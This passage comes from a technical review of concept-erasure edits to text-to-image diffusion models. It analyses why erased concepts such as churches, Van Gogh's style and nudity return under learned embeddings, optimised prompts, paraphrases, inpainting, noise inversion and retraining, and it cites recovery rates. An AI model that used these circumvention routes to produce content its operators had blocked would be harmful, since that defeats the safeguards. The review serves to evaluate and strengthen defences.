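For Van Gogh's style, the disagreement is reversed. Li and colleagues found that UCE barely lowered the CLIP score, while Zhang and colleagues reported a drop in recognition from 63% to 7%. In Zhang's test, CLIP chose from a list of labels that included the painter's name, "Starry Night scene" and "post-impressionist art". A picture that still looked like a Van Gogh could apparently count as erased if one of the other labels fitted better.

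The results for SPEED, now a baseline itself, are similarly confusing. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which trains small add-on modules. After SPEED erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, they measured a CLIP score of 19.3 on ordinary captions, while Li and colleagues had measured 26.5 on version 1.4. MACE, a fine-tuning method and the only other method in both celebrity tests, also scored much lower in the newer study, at 17.7 compared with 25.5, so the difference probably comes from the test.

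Another table in *GRACE* is harder to trust because it appears to contain a copying error. Its score for SPEED after erasing Snoopy, 20.90, matches the one Li and colleagues published for a different method, and three more rows show the same kind of match.

The two comparisons on Stable Diffusion XL also give different results. SPEED reduced nudity by 43% in the test by Gong and colleagues but by 16% in *Empty SPACE*, and the published set-ups don't explain the difference.

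### Prompts that nobody listed

Any unlisted embedding is the sum of a linear combination of the listed ones and a remainder orthogonal to them. An exact null-space edit leaves the output for the first part unchanged, so only the remainder can cause a shift. A short list therefore protects an unlisted prompt only to the extent that its embeddings are linear combinations of listed ones. In the example, the embedding (0.96, 0.28) had a remainder of length 0.28 and moved by 35%, while (0, 1) was all remainder.

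Zhang and colleagues argue that preserving a short list of related concepts is usually enough, because erasure mostly affects close neighbours. After erasing cassette players from FLUX, they tested seven other classes. Average recognition fell from 82.9% to 82.4% with the double projection and to 78.4% with UCE. The main text presents this as a test beyond the preserved list, but the appendix suggests that at least the loudspeaker, the class most like a cassette player, was on it. It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to unlisted concepts.

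Gandikota and colleagues ran a cleaner test, measuring the effect of UCE on 100 artists who appeared on neither of its lists. Repeating that test with SPEED and the double projection would show whether exact protection for some artists causes more damage to the rest.

Another approach is to make the edit depend on the prompt. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leave the weights alone and change the attention values while the model is generating. Their method, CARE, computes a direction

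d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

where t is the attention value of the erased concept and the rows of B are the attention values of M concepts to keep. This has the same form as the C⁻¹k* of the GAN edits. CARE then subtracts from each token's attention value its component along d. A gate scales the subtraction, and it is nearly closed when the value does not resemble t, so most unrelated prompts should pass almost unchanged whether or not anyone listed them.

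On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing Snoopy this way gave an FID of 4.4 for Mickey Mouse, compared with 23.4 for SPEED in a similar test. The two tests are roughly comparable, because another method tested in both papers scored 38.4 and 37.1. Closeness to Snoopy did not predict the damage well, since the FID was 2.0 for "dog" but 5.3 for "legislator".

Upman and colleagues still faced a trade-off between erasing and preserving concepts. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE preserved other concepts better than the same kind of edit without the list of concepts to keep, but it removed less of Mickey Mouse. Because the original weights remain in place, anyone who has the model can also skip the extra step when generating images.

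## Whether other text brings an erased concept back

Most of the erasure tests so far used prompts that name the erased concept. But a user can describe a church without using the word, and a programmer can give the model a vector that corresponds to no word. We can learn a good deal about such inputs from UCE's formula before looking at any images.

### One matrix in front of an unchanged network

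When UCE erases a concept with embedding cᵢ, the target is the output that the original matrix W_old gave for the guide gᵢ. Every term in the first bracket of UCE's formula then begins with W_old, so we can take it out as a common factor:

W = W_old M, where M = (Σ gᵢcᵢᵀ + B + λI)(A + B + λI)⁻¹

As before, A is the sum of ccᵀ over the edited embeddings, and B is the sum over the preserved embeddings. M does not depend on the layer, so it is the same for all 32 edited matrices.

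For any embedding x, an edited matrix computes W_old(Mx), the original matrix's output for the embedding Mx. Text enters the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 only through these matrices. The edit is therefore equivalent to multiplying every text embedding by M before it enters the original U-Net, and it leaves the part of the model that draws churches unchanged.

TIME's formula factors in the same way, and so does any other edit that uses only old outputs as targets and covers W_K and W_V in every layer. (SPEED edits only W_V, and LocoEdit only a few layers, so there the remapping applies to part of the text's influence.)

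M could still destroy information, if it sent different embeddings to the same place. For a single concept c of length 1, with nothing preserved,

M = I + (g − c)cᵀ/(1 + λ)

det M = (λ + cᵀg)/(1 + λ)

The determinant is the factor by which a matrix scales volumes, and it is zero only if the matrix maps some nonzero vector to zero. With λ = 0.1 and cᵀg = 0.6, the determinant of M is 0.64, so M loses no information.

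In a two-dimensional example where the erased name is c = (1, 0) and the guide is g = (0.6, 0.8), M maps the name to (0.64, 0.73), which is 91% of the way to the guide. But M also maps some other input to (1, 0), so the edited model computes the same attention keys and values for that input as the original model computed for the name.

This argument has two limits. First, if many names share one guide, M moves them closer together. At λ = 0.1, the difference between two orthogonal names of length 1 shrinks to 9% of its original size, and for embeddings of length 30 it shrinks to about a hundredth of a percent. The difference is still not zero, but it may be nearly lost in practice. Second, the determinant concerns all possible vectors, while the text encoder produces only some of them. The encoder may never output the vector that M turns into the erased concept, and only experiments can show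 whether it does.

### Vectors that correspond to no word

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested whether learned embeddings could bring back concepts erased by seven methods, including UCE. They did not change the edited models' weights. A learned embedding is a vector, fitted to example pictures of a concept, that replaces a word at the text encoder's input. The encoder must still turn this vector into a suitable text embedding, so bringing a concept back this way is harder than the algebra assumes.

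The test used the same ten object classes as the original UCE paper, with 500 images per class. The table gives the share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the object.

| Object | Unedited, named | UCE, named | UCE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 16.4% | 89.6% |
| Church | 79.6% | 10.0% | 82.2% |
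| Gas pump | 76.6% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 43.6% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Average | 77.9% | 2.9% | 59.4% |

On average, the learned embeddings restored about three quarters of the original recognition rate. Churches, French horns and garbage trucks came back completely.

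The search mostly failed to bring back golf balls and tench after UCE. Golf balls were also hard to bring back after two of the fine-tuning methods, at 28.6% and 28.4%, so the difficulty may come more from the search than from UCE. A different search might succeed where this one failed, so the 59.4% is best read as a lower bound.

Some fine-tuning methods protected better on average, but none kept the objects from returning. After ESD, recognition rose from 0.2% to 60.1%, about the same as for UCE. After the other three fine-tuning methods, it rose to between 40.3% and 45.5%.

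For painting styles, including Van Gogh's, Pham and colleagues asked 50 people to rate on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched the style of five reference paintings. Averaged over the seven erasure methods, the score was 1.31 for images made with the artist's name and 3.7 for images made with learned embeddings. Images made with the embeddings scored higher than the unedited model's images, probably because the embeddings had been fitted to the artist's paintings.

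### The input-filtering hypothesis

Pham and colleagues propose that erasure methods work as a kind of input filter, so the edited model stops responding to the concept's name and similar prompts but can still generate the concept. They also took embeddings learned on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased and gave them to the original Stable Diffusion, which then generated images in that style too. One possible explanation is that the edit barely affects those embeddings.

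For UCE, filtering is more than a hypothesis, because M is the filter. ESD and the other fine-tuning methods have no such factorisation, so the evidence that they filter their inputs is experimental. Pham and colleagues do not explain why such different methods would all do this.

One objection is that the learned embedding, which is fitted to pictures of churches, might be supplying information about churches that the erasure removed from the model. If so, the same method should also work for things that were never in the model's training data.

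Pham and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they tried learned embeddings for four film characters on unedited Stable Diffusion. Two appear many times in a large public collection of training images, and the other two appear rarely or never. Second, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. In both experiments, learned embeddings worked much worse for concepts that were rare or missing in the training data.

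These controls make the objection unlikely but don't rule it out. The results are example pictures without a success rate, and "much worse" still allows some success. A more convincing test would train a full-sized model without any churches and measure how often a learned embedding can make it generate one. For UCE, the algebra makes up for much of this gap because it shows independently that the original network is still there.

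In the few cases where learned embeddings failed to bring a concept back, the team found that the edited models could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts. The attack had failed partly because these models were damaged, which supports the hypothesis.

### Optimised prompts

Most users can't submit a vector, only text. Several teams have therefore tested prompts that a program has optimised to evoke an erased concept. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, erased ten everyday classes such as airplanes, dogs and ships from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. After UCE, a detector found the erased class in 18.5% of images made with its name and in 36.9% of those made with optimised prompts. The unedited model scored 96.1% and 95.0%. (Their benchmark also includes tests that start from an existing image.)

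*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher rate, 53.8%, on the same ten classes with a different kind of optimised prompt. The rate evidently depends on how the attacker chooses the prompts, so a low rate for one kind of prompt is weak evidence of a low rate for others.

### Descriptions that avoid the name

People can write a description of an erased concept without an optimiser, and the formula suggests why that description could still produce the concept. M barely moves an embedding that has little in common with that of the erased name, and the network can draw the same dog from many texts, some of whose embeddings will overlap very little with that of "dog".

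Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each of the ten classes. The paraphrases are more elaborate than a simple prompt and may omit the class name. The team generated 150 images per class from each type of prompt.

| Class | Unedited, simple | Unedited, paraphrased | UCE, simple | UCE, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 99.3% | 94.0% | 46.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 93.3% | 96.0% | 8.7% | 63.3% |
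| Airplane | 89.3% | 79.3% | 34.7% | 58.0% |
| Dog | 98.7% | 92.0% | 11.3% | 49.3% |
| Cat | 96.7% | 88.0% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| Average of all ten | 96.1% | 87.9% | 17.1% | 42.4% |

The paraphrases brought the average back to almost half of the unedited model's rate. The results varied widely by class, and cats didn't return any more often than before. One possible explanation, which Huang and colleagues did not test, is that birds and cars come in many kinds with their own names, while cats and deer offer fewer such alternatives. The name of a bird species needn't have an embedding close to that of "bird".

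They attribute the failures to UCE changing only the matrices that process text, which leaves it unable to detect a concept in the half-finished image. That can't fully explain the failures, because ESD fine-tunes the U-Net and did about as badly, going from 17.1% to 39.9%.

Short synonyms seem to be less of a problem. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that after UCE erased five objects at once, the models still suppressed them well when prompts used synonyms. Synonyms probably have similar embeddings, and at least one in that test ends in the same word as the original name, whose last token is the one UCE's code edits. The models also became worse at drawing the objects they were supposed to keep when prompts used synonyms for them.

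Results with longer descriptions look more like those of Huang and colleagues. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on short and long descriptions of 206 concepts, including 79 objects and 40 art styles. The descriptions left out the concepts' names, and people checked that they fitted. Most of the methods were noticeably less effective on the descriptions than on the names.

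### Why styles return more easily than characters

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, with about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. They applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a vision-language model to check whether the concept was present in the images. They also translated 1,000 of the prompts for each concept into five other languages and tried 1,000 optimised prompts.

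| Prompts | Styles, unedited | Styles, UCE | Characters, unedited | Characters, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied English prompts | 63.8% | 36.3% | 68.3% | 3.4% |
| Five other languages | 43.8% | 20.1% | 51.0% | 1.4% |
| Optimised | 33.9% | 20.6% | 39.3% | 2.0% |

UCE almost eliminated cartoon characters, whichever prompts the team used. But with the varied English prompts, the edited model still produced the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and other painters more than half as often as the original model did. The judge was right only about 83% of the time on test sets of known images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between characters and painters is far too large to come from such errors.

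A painter's style is probably connected to many more words than a character is. Subjects, periods and techniques can all suggest it, and editing the painter's name leaves those words mostly as they were. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), an erased Van Gogh style reappeared when the prompt mentioned the subject of one of his best-known paintings. That model had been edited with SPM, which isn't a closed-form method, so the example shows only that such associations exist, but it fits the earlier finding that Van Gogh's style survived UCE in long prompts and not in a short one.

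The optimised prompts were surprisingly weak in this test, as even the unedited model drew the styles less often from them than from ordinary English. Translating the prompts didn't help recover the concepts either, perhaps because names like "Picasso" are the same in all five languages.

Training can keep an erased concept from returning better than UCE does. Huang and colleagues' own method, Receler, trains a small add-on module against inputs that bring the concept back. After Receler, the ten everyday classes still appeared 17.6% of the time under paraphrases, and in the test by Moon and colleagues, the styles still appeared 3.8% of the time. But Receler took 100 minutes, compared with a few seconds for UCE, and did more damage to similar concepts. For the 100 words most similar to each style, the model drew the right thing 33.7% of the time after Receler, compared with 69.6% after UCE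 and 69.8% before any edit.

### Erasing the substitutes as well

In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this problem with RECE, a method that uses only closed-form edits. RECE starts with an ordinary UCE edit, then computes an embedding that still evokes the concept in the edited model, erases that embedding with the same formula, and repeats. The whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE.

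Erasing these embeddings unmodified made the model noticeably worse at drawing unrelated things. RECE therefore adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings short. UCE's change to a matrix shrinks to zero as the erased embedding approaches zero, so erasing a shorter embedding disturbs the model less.

Each round multiplies the weights by another matrix of the same kind as M, which means that the factorisation still holds:

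W = W_old M₁M₂M₃…

Determinants multiply, so three rounds with a determinant of 0.64 each would give 0.26. RECE confines the concept to a smaller and smaller part of the input space, where text is less likely to reach it, but in general doesn't delete it.

| Test | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, named: still recognised | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Churches, named: still recognised | 8.4% | 2.0% |
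| Garbage trucks, named: still recognised | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Other classes after erasing garbage trucks | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| Van Gogh erased: change in Van Gogh images (LPIPS) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Van Gogh erased: change in other artists' images (LPIPS) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Nudity erased: optimised prompts that succeed | 64.3% | 47.9% |

RECE improved every measure of erasure, but it made other results slightly worse for most concepts and much worse for garbage trucks. Only the last row tests whether RECE stops other text from bringing an erased concept back. That row averages results for three kinds of optimised prompt, and nearly half of the attempts still succeeded. For attacks on erased styles, Gong and colleagues show only example pictures.

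The results for objects all come from prompts with the object's name. For five of the ten objects, including French horns and gas pumps, Gong and colleagues skipped the extra rounds because UCE had already reduced the count to zero, so those five models are plain UCE models. A count of zero for the name did not justify skipping the rounds, because in the test by Pham and colleagues, learned embeddings brought French horns back in 99.4% of images from a plain UCE model and gas pumps in 73.0%.

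### Building the edit from what the layers produce

UCE and RECE represent a concept by text embeddings. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes PURE, which represents it by the outputs of the cross-attention layers during image generation. These outputs depend on the half-finished image as well as the text, so prompts with different wording may produce similar outputs. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full, under the name CASE, in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*.

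PURE takes six short prompts that name the concept and runs the model on each with ten different starting noises for ten denoising steps. For every layer this gives 600 output vectors, each averaged over the positions in the image. A standard decomposition finds the directions that account for 95% of their variation. PURE does the same for concepts to preserve, and combines the two sets of directions in a matrix

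E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

where P_F projects onto the directions to forget and P_R onto those to retain. The new weights are EW_K and EW_V.

E multiplies the old matrix on the left, whereas UCE's M multiplies it on the right. E therefore changes the matrix's output for every text, and each layer has its own E. If there is nothing to retain, E is I − P_F, which sets the forgotten directions to zero, so no text can restore them in that layer's attention values.

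A list of concepts to retain weakens this guarantee. Suppose there is one direction to forget and one to retain, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. E then shrinks the first to 0.6² = 36% of its length and doesn't remove it, so it can be undone in principle, just as M can. (The case for applying E to W_K is also less clear, because the layer's outputs are mixtures of attention values and not of attention keys.)

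To check whether outputs describe a concept better than text, the team trained a simple classifier on the six naming prompts and tested it on varied prompts for the same concept. The classifier recognised 12.0% of them using text embeddings and 64.3% using the same number of output vectors. These figures measure only how many relevant prompts it catches, so a classifier that also accepted many unrelated prompts could score just as well. The result would be stronger with a count of false alarms.

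The best evidence comes from a comparison by Moon and colleagues that changed only what the edit was built from. Erased concepts appeared in 39.2% of images when the edit was built from text embeddings, and in 13.9% when it was built from outputs. Preservation was about the same, at 61.3% and 60.6%. An edit built from the outputs of a single denoising step worked far worse, leaving the concept in 74.1% of images.

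The table compares PURE with UCE on three painters and three cartoon characters, using the prompts of the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. "Others kept" is the share of images in which the judge still recognised nine related painters or characters.

| | Unedited | UCE | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, varied prompts | 65.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% |
| Styles, optimised prompts | 55.5% | 32.7% | 17.4% |
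| Styles, others kept | 63.6% | 14.0% | 60.1% |
| Characters, varied prompts | 85.5% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| Characters, optimised prompts | 42.5% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Characters, others kept | 66.3% | 48.2% | 59.8% |

PURE removed much more of the painting styles than UCE did, although Picasso's style still appeared in 28.1% of images. UCE removed more of the characters. The PURE abstract's claim that paraphrases "consistently bypass" text-based edits is therefore too broad.

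UCE's 14.0% for other painters is odd, since it had little effect on them in most other tests. A difference in set-up, such as the choice of guide or the weight on preserved concepts, may have made UCE's result here worse than it needed to be.

Retention is PURE's weak point, as the algebra would suggest. In an experiment on erasing one cartoon character, the edit suppressed the character almost completely when there was no list of concepts to retain, but it also badly damaged other characters. As the list grew, the other characters recovered and the erased one began to come back, though more slowly than with an edit built from text embeddings.

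The PURE team tested learned embeddings only on nudity, where PURE had no list of concepts to retain. The attack succeeded in 51.4% of cases after UCE and in 23.2% after PURE. The most effective optimised prompts succeeded in 99.2% and 34.7%. Zeroing the forgotten directions therefore helps a good deal, but the model can evidently still draw the concept some of the time using the directions that remain. Neither the RECE team nor the PURE team repeated the learned-embedding test on churches, French horns and the other eight objects, so neither method can be compared directly with UCE's 59.4%.

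## What remains of an erased concept when no text names it

Diffusion models can take images as input as well as text, and they start every picture from noise. People use them to fill in part of a photograph, finish a rough picture or vary an existing one. A model that no longer draws a church when prompted for one might still complete a picture of a church whose tower is missing.

The factorisation W = W_old M shows that a model edited with UCE keeps the ability to draw churches, so tests without text measure how easily other inputs can trigger it. For models edited by fine-tuning, these tests are the main evidence of whether that ability remains.

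### Two accounts of erasure

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt stops steering the image towards the concept, but without a prompt the model is about as likely as before to generate pictures of it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate those pictures whatever the prompt.

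Classifier-free guidance starts from the model's prediction for an empty prompt, ε_θ(∅), and adds an amplified shift toward the prompt. Avoidance changes only this shift, whereas destruction also changes ε_θ(∅), which reflects how likely different pictures are without any text. We expect UCE to work by avoidance because it changes the prediction for the erased name and can affect ε_θ(∅) only by shifting the empty prompt's attention keys and values.

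Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painting styles. Four of them are UCE, its extension RECE and the two versions of ESD. The other three also use fine-tuning:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely.
- Task Vector trains a model to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
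- STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. "Named" means an ordinary prompt containing the concept's name. The last column shows how well each model still generates other things.

| Method | Named | Completed after 5 steps | Completed after 10 steps | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Unrelated concepts |
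|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | – | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 52.2% |

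All seven methods look successful in the first column. They differ on the other tests, and the methods that resist best also damage unrelated concepts most.

### Finishing someone else's picture

In the completion test, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the model with the concept erased runs the rest. When the unedited model ran the first ten steps, UCE's images showed the concept 62.1% of the time, not far below the unedited model's 78.0%.

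The half-finished picture already contains some of the concept. Since UCE's edit only replaces the text, the UCE model behaves like the unedited model with a different prompt from the fifth or tenth step onwards. UCE's result therefore depends on how much of the picture those first steps have already settled. Switching the unedited model to a neutral prompt at the same step would give a useful baseline for the fine-tuned methods.

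The model erased with gradient ascent provides a partial control. Given the same kind of half-finished pictures, it completed the concept only 1.1% and 3.2% of the time, so the context alone is not enough to produce the concept. General damage to the model can't explain these low rates, because the classifiers still recognised about half of the unrelated concepts it drew.

The inpainting test is harder to interpret. It hides the central part of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of pictures for UCE and ESD-x, 68.5% for ESD-u and 61.7% for gradient ascent, against 77.7% for the unedited model. But the classifier scores the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, so a model could score well on churches, for example, even if it retained nothing of that concept.

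The CLIP score inside the hidden area is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x and 23.9 for ESD-u. Gradient ascent scored 24.8, so by this measure it filled in slightly more of the concept than ESD-u did, the reverse of their order in the completion test. Task Vector, which had resisted completion, still produced recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

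### Extra noise and a guiding classifier

Another test keeps the original prompt and adds noise after each denoising step, so the image can deviate further from its usual path. The concept returned in 21.9% of UCE's images and 27.7% of ESD-u's. Selection accounts for part of the rise, because the team ran the test several times and kept the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept.

With standard samplers that already include some randomness, UCE's images showed the concept 16.9% and 18.3% of the time, and the added noise made little difference. ESD-u's images showed it 13.0% and 13.8% of the time with those samplers, and the added noise roughly doubled the rate. An erasure score measured with a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise during generation, may therefore overstate how well the erasure works with other samplers.

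Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the model still contains a weak trace of the concept, so it can't be evidence that such a trace exists.

In the last of these tests, a small classifier estimates from the half-finished latent whether the concept is present, and its gradient steers the image towards a higher estimate. The figures in the table come from Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a third-party summary whose other numbers match the study's own tables. In its results for classifier guidance combined with extra noise, UCE reached 75.6% and ESD-x 73.3%, almost the unedited rate, while gradient ascent stayed at 4.1%.

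This classifier learned what the concept looks like from examples, so the church could come from the classifier rather than the erased model. But the same kind of steering produced low scores for gradient ascent and STEREO, so the classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What the model draws instead

The two accounts also predict different replacements. If the prompt still steers the model towards churches but churches have become unlikely, the model should consistently generate something similar to a church. If the steering is disrupted, the replacements should vary.

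The team generated images at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked their CLIP embeddings. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily towards one replacement, while with ESD-x and ESD-u they switched more abruptly to varied images. The published comparison covers only these four methods.

UCE would be a poor fit for this test because it maps the erased name to a fixed guide concept, so a painter's name should consistently produce generic art. That consistency would look like destruction, even though the edit has destroyed nothing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

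### Retraining the erased model

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) examines whether a little extra training undoes erasures made with UCE and ESD. One of its two tests uses DreamBooth, a standard way of teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other reverses the aim of ESD's training, so that the model's predictions move towards the concept instead of away from it.

They report that erased concepts often returned with "substantial visual fidelity" after minimal training, and conclude that both methods suppress a concept without removing it. That is consistent with the algebra of UCE. But the argument is incomplete for erasure in general, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model things it has never seen. If a church appears after such training, the concept may have remained in the weights, or the model may have just learned it.

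Their formal criterion has the same problem. It counts a concept as not removed if a small change to the weights, perhaps with a changed prompt, lets the model produce it. Without a limit on "small", a concept that was never in the training data could also count as not removed.

A fairer measure would be the amount of training needed. If an erased model relearned churches in a tenth of the steps that a model trained without churches needed, that would be good evidence that something had remained. The second test also needs a check on where its training target comes from. In the paper's notation, the target comes from a model with weights θ, while θ′ denotes the erased model's weights. If θ means the unedited model, the target supplies the missing concept.

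### Whether a forgotten picture still has a likely starting noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) start from an image of the erased concept instead of a prompt. They use inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards, to estimate the starting noise from which the erased model would produce that image. They then check whether the model reproduces the image from that noise, and whether the noise resembles what random sampling would produce.

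In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the starting noise z has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its negative log-likelihood is

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + (n/2) log 2π, with n = 16,384

For random noise this averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The model would practically never start from noise with a much higher value.

Inverted photographs don't match random noise exactly even when nothing has been erased, so the team divides the distance between the erased concept's values and random noise by the same distance for ordinary photographs. If churches were 500 away and ordinary photographs 250, the ratio would be 2. The ratio should be high after a thorough erasure and near 1 if nothing was erased.

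The study tests nine erasure methods on concepts including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. All the methods still allowed good reconstructions, with an average PSNR (a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity) of at least 25 decibels. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many results were close to those of the unedited model. UCE was tested only on nudity and Van Gogh's style, so the study doesn't show how it performs on objects.

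The team also found that many different noise vectors can produce nearly the same picture. They began the search from ten unrelated photographs and arrived at ten clearly different vectors, each of which reproduced roughly the same erased picture. They suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable, since an edit would have to change what the model generates from every such vector.

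I would expect the likelihood test to miss one important case, however.

The formula depends only on the length of z, so a vector containing a faint outline of a church counts as likely if its length is typical, even though random sampling would almost never produce that outline.

A scrambled picture gives some idea of what inversion can do by itself. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a model that had erased churches. The model reproduced the jumble poorly, at 15 decibels, and the noise had a value of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. On the scale above, the jumble is about seven standard deviations from the average and the church about two. So the test distinguishes a natural picture from an unnatural one, at least in this example, but not a remembered church from any other natural picture.

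### Text, embeddings and inverted latents compared

*M-ErasureBench*, by Weng and colleagues, tests erased models with text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents (starting noise recovered from a picture). The embeddings and latents came from either the erased model or the unedited one. The table shows how often the erased class appeared when the inverted latents were used with an empty prompt and when the other inputs were used.

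| Input | UCE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that names the class | 18.5% | 26.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned embedding, from the unedited model | 35.7% | 41.2% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from the erased model | 90.4% | 91.1% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, from the unedited model | 95.2% | 57.3% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, from the erased model | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.4% |

UCE's 90.4% for learned embeddings is well above the 59.4% that Pham and colleagues found. The classes, the detector and the embeddings all differ. Here each embedding was fitted to a single reference picture, so it can more easily encode that particular picture.

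The row for latents from the unedited model is the most informative about the two accounts of erasure. With an empty prompt, the text doesn't steer the image, so only ε_θ(∅) matters. UCE reproduced the class from the unedited model's latents 95.2% of the time, which suggests that its ε_θ(∅) is nearly unchanged. ESD did so only 57.3% of the time, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model behaves without a prompt. The methods differ here even though both score above 90% in the last row.

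Naming the class in the prompt made the latents less effective. With latents from the erased model, the class still appeared more than half the time for all three methods. When the latents came from the unedited model, the rate was as little as 13 percentage points higher than with text alone.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which finds the region of the half-finished image that attends to the erased class and replaces it with fresh noise. For inverted latents from the erased model, IRECE lowered UCE's rate from 94.9% to 54.4% and ESD's from 92.9% to 35.1%. It runs during generation and doesn't change the model's weights.

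### From recovery to stored knowledge

Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept. But they note that an inverted latent inherently preserves information about the concept. When a model generates a bird from the latent of a bird picture, the bird may therefore come more from the latent than from the model.

*TINA+* (2026), a study of inversion without text, gives the strongest reason for caution. It reports that a search that optimises only reconstruction accuracy can produce recognisable images of the target even with a randomly initialised diffusion model, which has learned nothing. The images must therefore come from the search, so *TINA+* adds a constraint that keeps the latents along the path consistent with what the normal noising process would produce. The likelihood test of Rusanovsky and colleagues checks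 only the starting point of that path.

A random network is a good control for information that the input carries, but it can't rule out that the edited model reassembles the concept from its parts. A model trained without churches would still have learned to generate towers, arched windows and stone walls, and with enough help it might combine them into a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any ability to generate the concept as memory, even if it comes from generalisation. That definition is sensible for someone who wants the pictures never to appear, but less suitable for deciding whether an edit removed what the model had learned from pictures of churches.

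To control for reassembly, researchers could run the completion, classifier and inversion tests on a full-sized model that never saw the concept. Pham and colleagues trained a smaller model of this kind on handwritten digits. The full-sized model's recovery rates would show how much recovery is possible without a stored concept. An erased model's recovered churches would count as evidence of remaining knowledge only if it scored clearly above that baseline.
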